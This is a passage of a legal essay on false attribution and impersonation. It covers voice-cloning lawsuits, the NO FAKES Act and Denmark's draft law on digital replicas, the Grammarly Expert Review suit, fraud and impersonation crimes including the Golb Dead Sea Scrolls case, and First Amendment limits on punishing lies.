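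In July 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed the publicity and contract claims to go ahead but dismissed the false endorsement claims and most of the copyright claims. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) notes that the judge thought an exchange of online messages restricting the use of the recordings could plausibly amount to a binding contract. The trademark claims failed because the actors' voices were the service they sold, not a brand identifying the source of that service.

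Hardly anyone who listened to Lovo's synthetic voices would have known whose they were, so the audience had no false belief about Lehrman or Sage. The actors were the most clearly deceived, because they were misled about what they were recording for. The judge was only deciding which claims could proceed, but the result fits the general pattern. Claims that depend on confusion, unlike those that depend on consent, fail when the audience has never heard of the speaker. Musicians are now trying a similar approach. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports a proposed class action in which Isbell and others accuse Suno, which makes an AI music generator, of exploiting the attributes that identify them.

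### The NO FAKES Act

Publicity rights vary among U.S. states, so several members of Congress want a national right that addresses voice cloning. The main proposal is the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (S. 4591), which Senator Chris Coons introduced on 20 May. It is the fourth version in about three years, counting a 2023 discussion draft, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026).

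The bill would give every individual, famous or not, a property right to authorise *digital replicas* of her voice or appearance. A digital replica is a newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as her voice or likeness. It must also present her in a performance she never gave, or change the fundamental character of one she did. Anyone who made such a replica available to the public without permission could be sued.

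A person couldn't sell the right while alive, and creditors couldn't take it. They could license it for up to ten years at a time, in a signed document with a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses". A child's licence would need a court's approval, last no more than five years and end at 18. Union contracts that deal with digital replicas would be exempt from these limits. Work already made under a licence could stay in circulation after the licence ended.

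Under the bill, a person's heirs would hold the right for ten years after the person's death. They could renew it five years at a time, up to 70 years, as long as they kept using the person's voice or likeness publicly. Treating identity as property is furthest here from a concern with who is speaking. An actor's grandchildren could license a video in which he recommends a brand of watch that didn't exist in his lifetime. The bill would treat the video as an authorised replica, even though the actor neither said the words nor approved them.

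Only one of the bill's main exceptions depends on whether the replica is deceptive. It allows documentary, historical and biographical works to use a replica to depict the person as herself, with some fictionalisation, unless this gives the false impression that she took part. The other exceptions cover commentary, scholarship, satire and parody, fleeting or negligible uses, and news and sports reporting in which the replica is relevant to the story. None of the exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

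Under the bill, labelling a replica as unauthorised or AI-generated is not a defence. In 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office proposed a slightly different definition of a replica, covering recordings and images made to "realistically but falsely depict an individual", according to a comparison on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024). Even in that definition, "falsely" might mean only that the person didn't do what the recording or image shows, which a label doesn't change.

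The no-label rule is justified in some cases. A label doesn't help a woman who appears in a fake sex video, and labels tend to disappear when people copy a clip. But the rule also covers a clearly marked clone of the mayor's voice in a toothpaste advertisement, which would mislead nobody. The table shows the probable outcome of the three kinds of claim in four cases.

| | State publicity law | False endorsement | NO FAKES Act |
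|---|---|---|---|
| **A forged email in which the mayor thanks the bridge crew** | No | No | No |
| **A call to one resident in her cloned voice, asking for money** | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not |
| **A toothpaste advertisement in her cloned voice, clearly labelled** | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| **Ford's human imitation of Midler** | Yes, in California | Yes, if listeners were likely to think she had endorsed the car | No |

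The email falls outside the bill because it contains only text, and Hedwig's singing falls outside it because no computer generated it. Whether the bill covers the phone call is less clear. The call uses a digital replica, but the bill covers the "public display, distribution, transmission, or communication" of one, and the word "public" most naturally applies to the whole list. On that reading, the bill wouldn't cover a scammer who clones a daughter's voice to call her mother.

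Supporters nevertheless talk mostly about deception. Coons told the committee that AI can "make it look like we said things we never said", as Roll Call reported in *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's office complained of a "free pass" for scammers in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). The American Medical Association, in *Senate panel passes NO FAKES Act; AMA urges Congressional approval*, worries about fakes that impersonate trusted people to promote unproven treatments. A doctor whose face appears in such a video could sue under the bill, but a patient who believed it and stopped taking her medicine could not, because the bill gives the right to sue only to whoever holds the rights in the likeness, a child's parent or guardian, and, for recording artists, companies such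 as their record labels. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, gathered more than 16,000 signatures for the bill, and its members have a more direct interest, since unlicensed replicas compete with them for work.

### Takedowns and the case against the bill

Most replicas reach the public through websites that didn't make them, so much of the bill is about removal. A person who finds a replica of herself could send the website an electronically signed notice. In it, she would identify the material and state that she believes in good faith that it is unauthorised and that no exception applies. To keep its protection from liability, the website would have to take the material down as soon as is technically and practically feasible. Services built mainly around users' uploads would also have to remove matching copies uploaded later. They would find these copies using a *digital fingerprint*, an identifying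 code computed from the file.

The uploader can object, but not as easily. The counter-notice needs a handwritten signature witnessed by a notary, a statement under penalty of perjury, and an explanation of why the material is lawful. The website may then restore it after at least 14 days, unless the complainant has sued, but by then a joke about the week's news will have lost most of its audience.

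The bill's penalties also encourage platforms to remove content. An individual who knowingly posts an unauthorised replica would owe at least $5,000 per work. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work, or more if the actual losses were greater. Sending a knowingly false notice would cost at least $25,000, which should deter some abuse. However, the bill sets no penalty for a platform that removes a lawful parody to be safe. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that this would lead platforms to "aggressively over-remove lawful content", but TikTok and YouTube support the bill.

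The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the group, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill fails to target the real privacy harms of AI replicas and would add another layer of internet censorship. The group had objected to the 2025 version because it would make websites install filters and let people unmask an anonymous uploader based only on their own claim. The 2026 text keeps both features in some form. Anyone who has sent a proper notice can ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify the uploader, and if the paperwork is in order, the clerk must issue it without a judge first considering whether the replica is unlawful. Someone who anonymously posts a satire about his employer would have reason to worry about being identified, even if he would eventually win in court.

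Critics have already won some changes. Ramsey (2024), a law professor, told the Senate that an earlier draft imposed strict liability (liability without fault) and would deter lawful speech. Under the 2026 text, someone who posts a replica is liable only if they know it is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out, and most platforms are liable only after a notice or a court order. Makers of general AI tools are not liable unless they design or market a product mainly for making unauthorised replicas of particular people.

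FIRE's *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, which is about the 2025 version, describes a hypothetical teacher who faces thousands of dollars in damages for showing her class an AI-generated Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy. She would probably be safe under the 2026 text, which excludes accredited nonprofit schools and their staff when they have no commercial purpose. If she posted the video on her own channel, she would have to rely on the exception for historical works, and a very realistic Reagan might fail its test for false impressions.

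These objections are stronger against the takedown system, which would remove speech before any court had ruled on it, than against the right itself. Congress could keep the right and require a court order before removal, though someone depicted in a fake sex video would then have to wait for the order.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, after senators including Mike Lee, Alex Padilla and Ted Cruz raised concerns, mostly about free speech. On 30 September, Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. If Congress passed the bill, states would keep any digital replica laws they had by 2 January 2025, along with laws on sexual or election-related replicas.

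### Denmark's proposal

Denmark's government took a similar approach in a draft amendment to the Copyright Act, published for consultation in July 2025 and planned to take effect at the end of March 2026. The draft would forbid sharing realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's appearance or voice with the public without consent, until 50 years after the person's death. It would protect everyone, although copyright law normally protects works and performances rather than a person's appearance.

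The draft would generally require consent for realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance. Its main exception, for satire, parody and social criticism, wouldn't apply to misinformation that seriously endangered other people's rights or important interests. A politician could therefore object to a serious-looking deepfake even if it fooled no one, but to a satirical one only if it was likely to mislead people and do serious harm. Like the American bill, the draft wouldn't cover a forged letter, because it is limited to voices and appearances.

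### Advice in real people's names

Companies can also exploit a person's identity in text. In August 2025 Grammarly, a writing assistant owned by the company Superhuman, launched a tool called Expert Review for its paying customers. Grammarly says it has 40 million daily users. Customers who uploaded a draft saw the message "finding experts to review your piece". Comments then appeared beside particular passages under the names of real people, including Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Angwin. Those in Angwin's name included "Lead with personal stake" and "Sharpen the opening". According to her complaint, Superhuman had neither asked nor told any of these people. She learned of her inclusion from an article by another journalist, Casey Newton, who had found his own name in the tool.

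She filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York on 11 March 2026, on behalf of everyone whose name the tool had used without consent. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reported that some of the academics named in the tool were dead, and that Grammarly had withdrawn it.

Angwin makes two complaints about the tool. The first is that Superhuman used her name to sell subscriptions at $12 a month and paid her nothing. The second is that Superhuman attributed advice to her that she never gave and might disagree with, so a customer who got a bad grade after following it might blame her. The second complaint concerns false attribution and doesn't depend on whether the advice was good. But the publicity claims rest on the first, and the advice matters legally mainly because attributing it to her was how Superhuman used her name.

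Superhuman's best answer to the second complaint is that it never quite said Angwin wrote the comments. Customers read that the software was "applying ideas from" her, and those who clicked on a comment read that the suggestion was "inspired" by her. Angwin replies that the company designed the tool so that customers would think the experts had given the feedback, or were at least connected with it. Placing a comment under her name in the margin, where an editor's comments normally go, is much closer to speaking for her than telling a student to "do what Angwin would do", which doesn't attribute words to anyone. A qualification that appears only after a click will also reach some customers too late. In a publicity case, even a clear disclaimer might not protect the company, because her name would still help sell the product.

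Angwin has also argued for a stronger federal right. In a New York Times essay quoted in FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026), she points out that some states protect people only against advertising and others protect only celebrities, and she calls the NO FAKES Act too narrow. The bill would not have helped her, because Expert Review used her name, not a replica of her voice or face. Adding names to the bill would close that gap but leave another for noncommercial uses. Suppose a student built a free version of the tool as a hobby and removed the words "inspired by". His users would be more thoroughly deceived than Grammarly's were, and Angwin would be just as unable to vouch for the advice, but her publicity claim would be much weaker because he was selling nothing.

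## Fraud and impersonation offences

A stranger who emails the residents in the mayor's name can usually avoid a publicity claim because he isn't selling anything. He may still have committed a crime, depending on whom he pretended to be and what he hoped to achieve. The United States has no general offence of false attribution, but several narrower offences cover parts of it. The table describes five of them and a civil FTC rule.

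| | Whose identity | Intent | Must anyone be deceived? | Is loss required? | Is true content a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wire fraud** (federal) | Anyone's or no one's | To get money or property by deceit | No | No | No, if the lie about the source mattered |
| **Forgery, third degree** (New York) | A real or invented person's | To defraud, deceive or injure | No | No | No |
| **Identity theft, second degree** (New York, felony version) | A real person's | To defraud, while committing or attempting a felony | No | Only if the felony requires it | Only if it defeats the felony charge |
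| **Posing as a federal officer** (18 U.S.C. 912) | A federal officer's or employee's, real or invented | To pretend to the office; courts disagree about whether more is needed | No | No | No |
| **Criminal impersonation, second degree** (New York) | A real person's | To gain a benefit, or to injure or defraud someone | No | No | No |
| **FTC impersonation rule** (civil) | A government body's or a business's, or that of someone acting for either | None for a violation; knowledge for a civil penalty | No | No | No |

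An impostor can break any of the six laws even if the attempt to deceive fails. A prosecutor therefore doesn't have to find a victim who believed the impostor, though such a victim makes intent easier to prove.

### Money and borrowed names

Wire fraud means using phone calls, emails or other interstate communications in a scheme to get money or property by deceit. The lie can be about anything that would matter to the person who hears it. Suppose a stranger posing as the mayor writes to residents asking for donations to the bridge repairs, and passes every dollar to the repair fund. The content of his appeal is true, but he could still be guilty if people gave because of the mayor's name.

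The Supreme Court's decision in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) supports that result. A contractor working on public structures in Philadelphia had promised to buy paint supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed along paperwork from the real suppliers. The contractor argued that the state had got the repairs it paid for. The Court upheld the convictions because prosecutors don't have to show that a fraudster meant to cause the victim a financial loss.

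Wire fraud requires the defendant to be after money or property, which excludes a forged resignation letter that costs nobody anything. This requirement also makes wire fraud a poor fit for the false net neutrality comments. The broadband companies lost money, because they had paid for real supporters and received made-up responses, but the people whose names the marketing firms used lost no property.

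Identity theft laws generally punish the use of someone's identity as a means to another crime, which limits how far they protect people who are falsely quoted. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that adds two years in prison for using a real person's identifying details during certain felonies. David Dubin had overbilled Medicaid, the public health insurer for people on low incomes, for a patient's psychological testing. Because the bill included the patient's name and number, prosecutors charged him with identity theft as well as fraud. The Court rejected the extra charge because Dubin had lied about how and when the testing took place, not about who received it. It held that the misuse of the identity has to be central to the crime. The Court's distinction resembles the one between false content and a false source, but a false source still isn't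 enough for a conviction under this law without the other crime.

### Posing as the government

Section 912 of the federal criminal code covers anyone who falsely pretends to be a federal officer or employee and either acts in that role or uses it to demand or obtain money, a document or something else of value. The maximum sentence is three years. A man who tells a woman in a bar that he works for the FBI has probably not acted in the role, but he has if he then questions her about her neighbour. An impostor can commit the offence even if everything else he says is true, for example by posing as a tax inspector and demanding tax that the neighbour really owes.

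Congress removed the words "with intent to defraud" from the federal impersonation statute in 1948, and appeals courts have since disagreed about whether prosecutors must still prove that intent. Even under the older wording, the Supreme Court didn't require a plan to take money. It applied the statute to a man who posed as an officer to get information.

The office an impostor claims to hold doesn't have to exist. In *United States v. Barnow* (1915), a man claimed that the government employed him to sell sets of presidential papers. No such job existed, but the Court held that the law still applied because it protects the government's good name as well as people's money. The impostor therefore also wrongs the body whose authority he borrows. The philosophers' argument from authority would suggest much the same, except that here the authority belongs to an office rather than a person.

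The scammers who cloned Steve Moser's voice posed as a county officer, so section 912 wouldn't apply to them, but states have similar laws. New York's separate provision on pretending to be a public servant requires intent to make someone submit to the pretended authority, give money or otherwise act in reliance on it. Read literally, this could cover the harmless email in which the mayor appears to thank the bridge crew, if the stranger wanted residents to use the bridge again.

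The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) extends similar protection to companies. It forbids people in interstate commerce from posing as a government body or business, or as an official or agent of one, and from falsely claiming a connection with one. The false claim must be material, meaning roughly that it would affect a consumer's choices. According to Mondaq's *FTC's New Impersonation Rule Takes Effect Today*, the rule lets the agency seek civil penalties from marketers who break it.

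The FTC's impersonation rule covers a caller who falsely claims to be from a person's bank, but not one who falsely claims to be that person's daughter. The FTC's *Proposed Amendments to Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* would extend the ban to impersonating individuals. The proposal would also apply to companies that supply goods or services they know, or have reason to know, a customer will use for unlawful impersonation. A voice-cloning company that ignored obvious signs of fraud could therefore be liable. In December 2024, the FTC announced an informal hearing on the proposal.

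The FTC apparently hasn't adopted the part of its proposal about impersonating individuals. The proposal would have retitled the rule, but the FTC (2026) still used the old title in September, when it asked whether to update the rule to address platforms' role in impersonation scams. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's complaint that search engines, social media and online marketplaces profit from advertisers, legitimate or not. The gap for individuals mostly affects penalties, because wire fraud law already covers a scammer who poses as someone's daughter to ask for money, and the FTC can pursue deceptive business practices under its general powers. States are also adding civil and criminal liability for AI copies of real people, according to *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 post by the law firm Wiley Rein.

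### A confession from the wrong scholar

Most of these laws leave open what should happen when an impostor wants neither money nor official power. New York's courts had to decide this in a case about the Dead Sea Scrolls, ancient Jewish manuscripts found in caves near Qumran in the 1940s and 1950s. Most academics think a sect living nearby wrote them. Norman Golb, of the University of Chicago, argued that people brought them from libraries in Jerusalem and hid them in the caves when the Romans attacked the city in 70 CE.

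Museums began a series of exhibitions about the scrolls in 2006. Golb's son Raphael thought the museums were ignoring his father's theory and campaigned online against the scholars involved. In August 2008, using the name Peter Kaufman, he published an article that accused Lawrence Schiffman, a professor at New York University, of plagiarising his father.

The same day, Golb opened an email account in Schiffman's name and wrote to four of Schiffman's graduate students. Posing as Schiffman, he told them that someone was trying to expose a "minor failing" of his and that they must keep the article away from other students because his career was at stake. He wrote to Schiffman's colleagues in similar terms. He then sent the dean and the provost what looked like a confession: "I should have cited Dr. Golb's articles when using his arguments". He explained, still as Schiffman, that conferences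 around the world would have banned him if he had credited Dr. Golb. An administrator replied that he had asked a dean to investigate. Golb forwarded this reply to the student newspaper, again as Schiffman, and asked it not to mention the matter.

He impersonated other scholars too. He posed as Frank Cross, a retired Harvard professor, and told four academics that Bart Ehrman, who was due to lecture at one of the exhibitions, had "put his foot in his mouth again". He also posed as Jonathan Seidel, of the University of Oregon, to criticise a Toronto museum's curator to its trustees and to ask her whether she planned to answer criticisms by Golb's father, Norman. Dozens of scholars were also sent emails in Seidel's name that called Norman Golb's work "filth". It is unclear why Golb would insult his father.

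A Manhattan jury convicted him in 2010 on 30 counts, including criminal impersonation, forgery and identity theft, and the judge sentenced him to six months in jail.

### Punished for the source

In *People v Golb* (2013), five judges of New York's Appellate Division, First Department, upheld all of Golb's convictions except one for identity theft. Golb said he had meant the emails as satirical hoaxes. The judges replied that he had wanted readers to believe the scholars wrote them, and had expected this to harm the scholars and help him or his father.

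He also argued that the trial judge should have let him prove, as a defence, that the emails were true. The judges rejected this argument because he was prosecuted "only for giving the false impression that his victims were the actual authors", not for what the emails said. They wrote that the First Amendment lets people criticise someone, but not deliberately mislead readers into thinking that the criticism comes from that person.

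This is as clear a statement as American courts have made that false attribution differs from false content. The court's refusal to allow a truth defence follows from that difference. Even if Golb had proved that Schiffman used the ideas of Golb's father without credit, Schiffman still hadn't admitted it or told his students to hide an article. Proof of the plagiarism would have been a good defence of the Kaufman article in a libel case, but it wouldn't have shown that Schiffman wrote the emails.

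The ruling's claim that the content played no part is less convincing. The confession could harm Schiffman only because of its content. If Golb had used the same account to congratulate the graduate students on their exams, the message would have been just as falsely attributed, but the prosecutor would have struggled to prove any intent to harm.

### How much harm is enough

New York's highest court gave more attention to harm. The trial judge had told the jury that a benefit could be "any gain or advantage" and had not defined injury. In *People v Golb*, Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) agreed with Golb that the law can't cover every injury or benefit, however slight. Earlier cases had mostly involved money or interference with the government. One defendant used his brother's name to get a loan. Another damaged someone's car, then phoned the police posing as the owner and declined to press charges.

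The majority added harm to reputation as a third kind of injury, reasoning that many people, especially academics, value their reputations at least as much as their property. It found enough evidence that Golb had intended "real harm" and not just a prank to cause temporary embarrassment, and upheld nine convictions for criminal impersonation.

The court overturned five other convictions. Four were for opening email accounts in scholars' names, which harmed nobody until he used them. The fifth was for the email in which he posed as Seidel and asked the Toronto curator what she thought of the two theories and whether she would reply to his father. The curator didn't know who was asking, but the questions didn't show that he intended to injure anyone. The court also overturned the remaining identity theft conviction, which relied on the felony of falsifying the university's business records,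 because sending the university an email doesn't falsify its records.

The court upheld all the forgery convictions in a single paragraph. Third-degree forgery requires an intent to "defraud, deceive or injure", and the majority thought it enough that Golb had deceived people. So the harmless question to the curator, though no longer criminal impersonation, was apparently still forgery. For a while, then, New York punished false attribution alone, at least in writing.

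Golb then challenged his convictions in federal court as unconstitutional. By then, a New York judge had reduced his sentence to two months. Jacobs (2017), in *Golb v. Attorney General of the State of New York*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the state court's reading of the forgery law was plainly unconstitutional, because it would make criminals of whistleblowers and novelists who use false names. He avoided striking down the whole law by reading "deceive" more narrowly, as cheating someone or depriving them of something by deception. Second Circuit Criminal Law Blog's *Of Dead Sea Scrolls and Criminal Impersonation* suggests that courts may cite the opinion mostly for this point.

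The appeals court accepted the impersonation law, but the jury had convicted Golb before the law was narrowed. Jacobs therefore reviewed the emails to see which convictions might have rested on an injury too slight to count under the narrowed law. The table shows what happened to each conviction.

| What Golb did | Criminal impersonation | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Sent five emails as Schiffman about the plagiarism charge | Conviction stands | Conviction stands |
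| Wrote to the Toronto trustees as Seidel | Fell in 2017 | Fell in 2017 |
| Sent two emails as Seidel calling his father's work "filth" | Fell in 2016 | Fell in 2017 |
| Mocked Ehrman as Cross | Fell in 2017 | Fell in 2017 |
| Asked the curator a question as Seidel | Fell in 2014 | Fell in 2017 |
| Opened four email accounts | Fell in 2014 | No conviction |

Jacobs had little doubt that Golb intended serious injury with the emails in Schiffman's name, since Golb had acknowledged at trial that plagiarism is among the most serious offences an academic can commit. The Ehrman email was so "mild and puerile" that Golb might only have meant to embarrass him. Golb could have sent the message to the trustees just to annoy, and his purpose in the "filth" emails was too unclear for the court to be confident that he had intended serious injury.

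### Criminal libel under another name?

Chief Judge Jonathan Lippman, dissenting in part in 2014, would have dismissed the whole case. He thought a prosecutor could charge almost any pseudonymous message under the impersonation law, because almost everyone who writes under another name hopes to gain something or to affect someone. The majority's limit on the law came too late for this jury, which had never heard it. He also thought damage to reputation should be left to civil lawsuits. Criminal libel, the offence of defaming someone, had fallen out of use because prosecutors tended to use it against protected speech, and New York had repealed its version decades earlier. In his view, the majority had brought it back through the impersonation and forgery laws.

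Golb's lawyers, Kuby and Rudin, developed the same argument in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to the US Supreme Court. They pointed out that a court can discover an intent to damage someone's reputation only by reading the words, and concluded that the law restricts speech because of its content. They also doubted that anyone could reliably distinguish damage to a reputation from embarrassment. The appeals support them on this, since New York's highest court found nine emails harmful enough for criminal impersonation, the first federal court found seven and the second found five.

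The appeals also undermine the 2013 claim that content was irrelevant. All ten emails had a false source, and what they said largely determined which convictions survived. But using content as evidence of intent isn't the same as punishing it. Judges have to read a forged cheque to learn how much the forger wanted, and that doesn't make forgery law a restriction on ideas. The comparison only partly supports New York's position, because a forged cheque takes money from an account, while an email damages a reputation by changing what readers think.

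The objection that Golb was in effect prosecuted for criminal libel is weaker for the emails in Schiffman's name than for the rest. An ordinary criminal libel law would have targeted the Kaufman article, which accused Schiffman directly. None of the surviving convictions concerns that article or anything else Golb wrote under an invented name, so he was free to call Schiffman a plagiarist publicly but not to tell the university that Schiffman had admitted it. Even if the accusation were true, libel law wouldn't have protected the false confession on that ground, because Golb knew that Schiffman hadn't confessed. In the Ehrman email, by contrast, Cross's name only gave more weight to an insult that Golb was free to publish himself. Lippman's fear that the law would punish ordinary academic rudeness was justified for that email until the federal court intervened.

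It is also fair to ask why this needed a criminal court, as two lawyers do in *Dead Sea Scrolls Impersonation Case Convictions Partially Affirmed*, on Eric Goldman's blog. One wonders why the scholars didn't simply sue for defamation. The other, Goldman, a law professor who has himself been the subject of complaints to his dean, compares such campaigns to insect bites. According to Golb's petition, Schiffman himself testified that "no one believed" the confession, and no witness described any damage to his reputation. But the university did follow up the allegations, and a scholar who has to explain to his employer that he never confessed to plagiarism has suffered more than a minor annoyance. As Rini and Cohen describe, the forger has forced him to speak. That is a good reason to give him a remedy, but a weaker reason to jail the forger.

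Lippman saw no constitutional objection to prosecuting someone for impersonating a scholar, as Golb had impersonated Schiffman, provided that the charge was identity theft and the prosecution proved a specific injury other than harm to reputation. The judges disagreed about which harms count. For forgery, the 2014 majority was satisfied that Golb had deceived people, but under the 2017 ruling a private impostor who uses a false signature commits a crime only if he also intends to injure someone, cheat them or gain something significant. Laws on posing as an official come closer to punishing the false attribution itself, since it can be enough that the impostor acts in the role or wants people to rely on it.

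The friend who sent the shopkeeper an apology in the mayor's name has therefore probably committed no crime. New York counts a gain to another person, so a prosecutor could argue that the friend wanted the mayor to benefit. But a shopkeeper's goodwill looks like the kind of slight benefit that the 2014 ruling excludes. None of these offences depends on the mayor's complaint that the apology was hers to make.

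## Impersonation under the First Amendment

The friend who forged the mayor's apology has probably committed no crime. A state could make such a forgery a crime, but the law would have to comply with the First Amendment. *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) is the leading U.S. Supreme Court case on whether the government may punish a lie simply because it is a lie.

At his first public meeting as a board member of a California water district in 2007, Xavier Alvarez introduced himself as a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor and been "wounded many times by the same guy". None of this was true, and he seems to have gained nothing from it except a little respect. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to claim a military medal falsely, with up to a year in prison if the medal was the Medal of Honor. Alvarez pleaded guilty but kept his right to argue on appeal that the Act was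 unconstitutional.

Six of the nine justices agreed with him, but they split four to two over the reason. Justice Kennedy, who had also written the *Masson* opinion, wrote for the four. The government argued that false statements have no value in themselves, citing several earlier opinions. Kennedy replied that those opinions all concerned defamation, fraud or some other harm that the law already recognised, and that the Court had never considered a law that "targets falsity and nothing more". He objected that the Act covered even lies whispered at home, and that if Congress could punish lies about medals, it could draw up a list of other subjects on which lying was a crime.

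Kennedy therefore applied strict scrutiny, and the Act failed. The government had no evidence that people like Alvarez had lowered the public's opinion of the medal. The press and the public had exposed and ridiculed him, and an online register of medal winners would let anyone check such claims.

Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied intermediate scrutiny, which he thought suitable for lies about easily checked facts, as opposed to claims about history or religion. He pointed out that some lies are useful because they spare embarrassment or calm a panic. He also feared selective prosecution, for example of a pacifist who falsely claims to be a war hero, while liars in other political groups go free. But he thought Congress could pass a narrower law, perhaps one that required the lie to cause specific harm or at least to be material. The three dissenting justices would have upheld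 the Act.

### Officials and everyone else

The government had also pointed out that courts accept laws against posing as an official. Kennedy answered that these laws "protect the integrity of Government processes, quite apart from merely restricting false speech". His examples included section 912, which makes it a crime to pose as a federal officer, and a ban on using the FBI's name to suggest that it has approved a message. He added that his opinion did not imply that such laws were vulnerable.

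This explanation doesn't account for why Kennedy demanded evidence of harm for one law and not the other. He quoted an older decision that said section 912 protects the "general good repute and dignity" of government service, but he didn't ask for evidence that impostors had damaged it. The Stolen Valor Act also protected the good repute of a government institution, the system of military honors, and there he demanded evidence that lies had damaged it. The reason is probably that someone posing as an official can make people open their doors and answer questions, whereas someone lying about a medal is seeking admiration. Breyer came closer to saying this when he wrote that laws against impersonating officials usually "focus on acts of impersonation, not mere speech", and may require proof that the impostor got someone to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done.

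The government's interest doesn't depend on whether the impersonator uses a real official's name. Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Tomsha-Miguel* (2014) describes a tax preparer in California who wanted to reassure a worried client. She wrote herself a letter on a congressman's letterhead, signed it with the name of an aide who didn't exist, and forwarded it. The client contacted the congressman, and a jury convicted her under section 912. She misquoted no real aide, but she still falsely invoked the authority of the congressman's office.

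Kennedy's reasoning would therefore protect the mayor as an official but not the shopkeeper, because forging an email from a shop doesn't harm any government process. His opinion leaves private people protected against harms that courts already recognise, such as fraud and defamation, and against lies told to gain a material advantage.

Breyer's opinion is more helpful to people who are falsely quoted. He observed that laws against lying are usually limited, often by requiring harm to an identifiable victim, and he included emotional harm and harm to dignity or privacy. He thought trademark law was perhaps the closest comparison to the Stolen Valor Act, because infringement confuses customers about the source of a product. But he stressed that trademark law covers commercial activity and typically requires likely confusion. A quotation or letter falsely attributed to the shopkeeper has an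 identifiable victim, whereas Alvarez's boast was only about himself. A law that protected private people against false attribution would have a reasonable chance of being upheld under Breyer's approach if it required some specific harm.

False attribution also weakens Kennedy's argument that the remedy for false speech is true speech. Once residents know that strangers send emails in the mayor's name, they have reason to doubt an email in which she denies sending the others. She can hold a press conference instead, but most private people can't. And if Rini and Cohen are right, having to issue a denial is part of the injury, so the denial can't fully repair it.

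### Is a signature part of the content?

American judges don't always separate a message's content from its source. If they count the name at the bottom of an email as part of its content, they normally apply strict rather than intermediate scrutiny to a ban on false signatures.

The current test for whether a law is content-based comes from *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022), a U.S. Supreme Court case about billboards. Austin, Texas, let businesses put digital signs on their own premises but didn't let anyone digitise a sign that advertised something elsewhere. A federal appeals court held that this rule was content-based because an official had to read a sign and ask "who is the speaker and what is the speaker saying" to apply it. The Supreme Court majority called that view "too extreme". It held that a law is content-based if it singles out speech for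 its topic, idea or message. Austin's officials read signs only to find out whether the thing advertised was on the same site, and what the sign said about it made no difference. The majority cautioned that a legislature can't disguise a rule about topics as a rule about a sign's purpose, and that a neutral-looking rule may still be content-based if the reason for it is hostility to a message.

A ban on false signatures seems to pass this test, because an official would read the email only to find out whose name was on it.

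By contrast, two other decisions treat a name as part of the content of speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), which concerned anonymous leaflets, the Supreme Court treated the author's name as part of a document's contents, which the author may include or leave out. *Vidal v. Elster* (2024) concerned Steve Elster's attempt to register "Trump too small" as a trademark for shirts and hats. Federal law bars registering a trademark that contains a living person's name without that person's written consent. The Court held that this rule doesn't discriminate by viewpoint, because it applies to praise as well as mockery (the trademark office had also turned down "Welcome President Biden"). But it held that the rule is content-based, because it depends on whether the trademark contains a name.

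A ban on false signatures would also depend on a name and a lack of consent. One could reply that "Trump too small" is a joke about Trump, while a signature tells readers who is speaking. The official summary of *Elster* makes this reply harder to defend, since it treats even which manufacturer a product came from as part of the trademark's content. The Court hasn't ruled on false signatures, but *Elster*, its closest decision, suggests that a general ban on false attribution would be content-based but viewpoint-neutral.

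Content-based laws sometimes survive. The Court upheld the rule in *Elster* because American law has long restricted trademarks that contain names. But it called its decision narrow, and Elster could still sell his shirts without registering the trademark, whereas a criminal ban would stop the speech itself. Under *Alvarez*, a state may punish a type of speech that the Court hasn't yet identified as unprotected if persuasive evidence shows a long tradition of punishing it. Forgery is a very old crime, so a state could make this argument, but it would need to show that the tradition includes forged words that caused no loss.

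### A false deputy

Lower courts have mostly upheld impersonation laws since *Alvarez*. The first important test came within weeks, in the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Chappell*. In 2009 a park police officer stopped Douglas Chappell for speeding near Washington. Chappell said he was a deputy sheriff, a job he had left about a year earlier. He pointed out that his driving licence photo showed him in uniform, and he made up an employee number when the officer asked for one. A magistrate judge sentenced him to six months' probation, 40 hours of community service and a $250 fine for impersonating a police officer.

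Virginia's law forbade anyone to "falsely assume or pretend to be" a police officer, even if the impostor did nothing else. Chappell argued that this would make criminals of actors, children playing cops and robbers, and guests at costume parties. The majority thought this ludicrous. It read "falsely" as requiring an intent to deceive, and held that the law dealt with a kind of identity theft closer to conduct than to speech. It also explained that Kennedy's proposed remedy wouldn't work because a person approached in the street by a supposed officer has no time to look him up in a register.

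Judge Wynn noted in dissent that the remarks about impersonation in *Alvarez* weren't part of what the Court had decided, and that the laws the Court mentioned required more than Virginia's did. Section 912 applies only if the impostor acts in the role or obtains something. Other states require an impostor to intend that someone submit to his pretended authority. Virginia punished the claim alone, even a boast in a bar, and Wynn thought this made its law more like the Stolen Valor Act.

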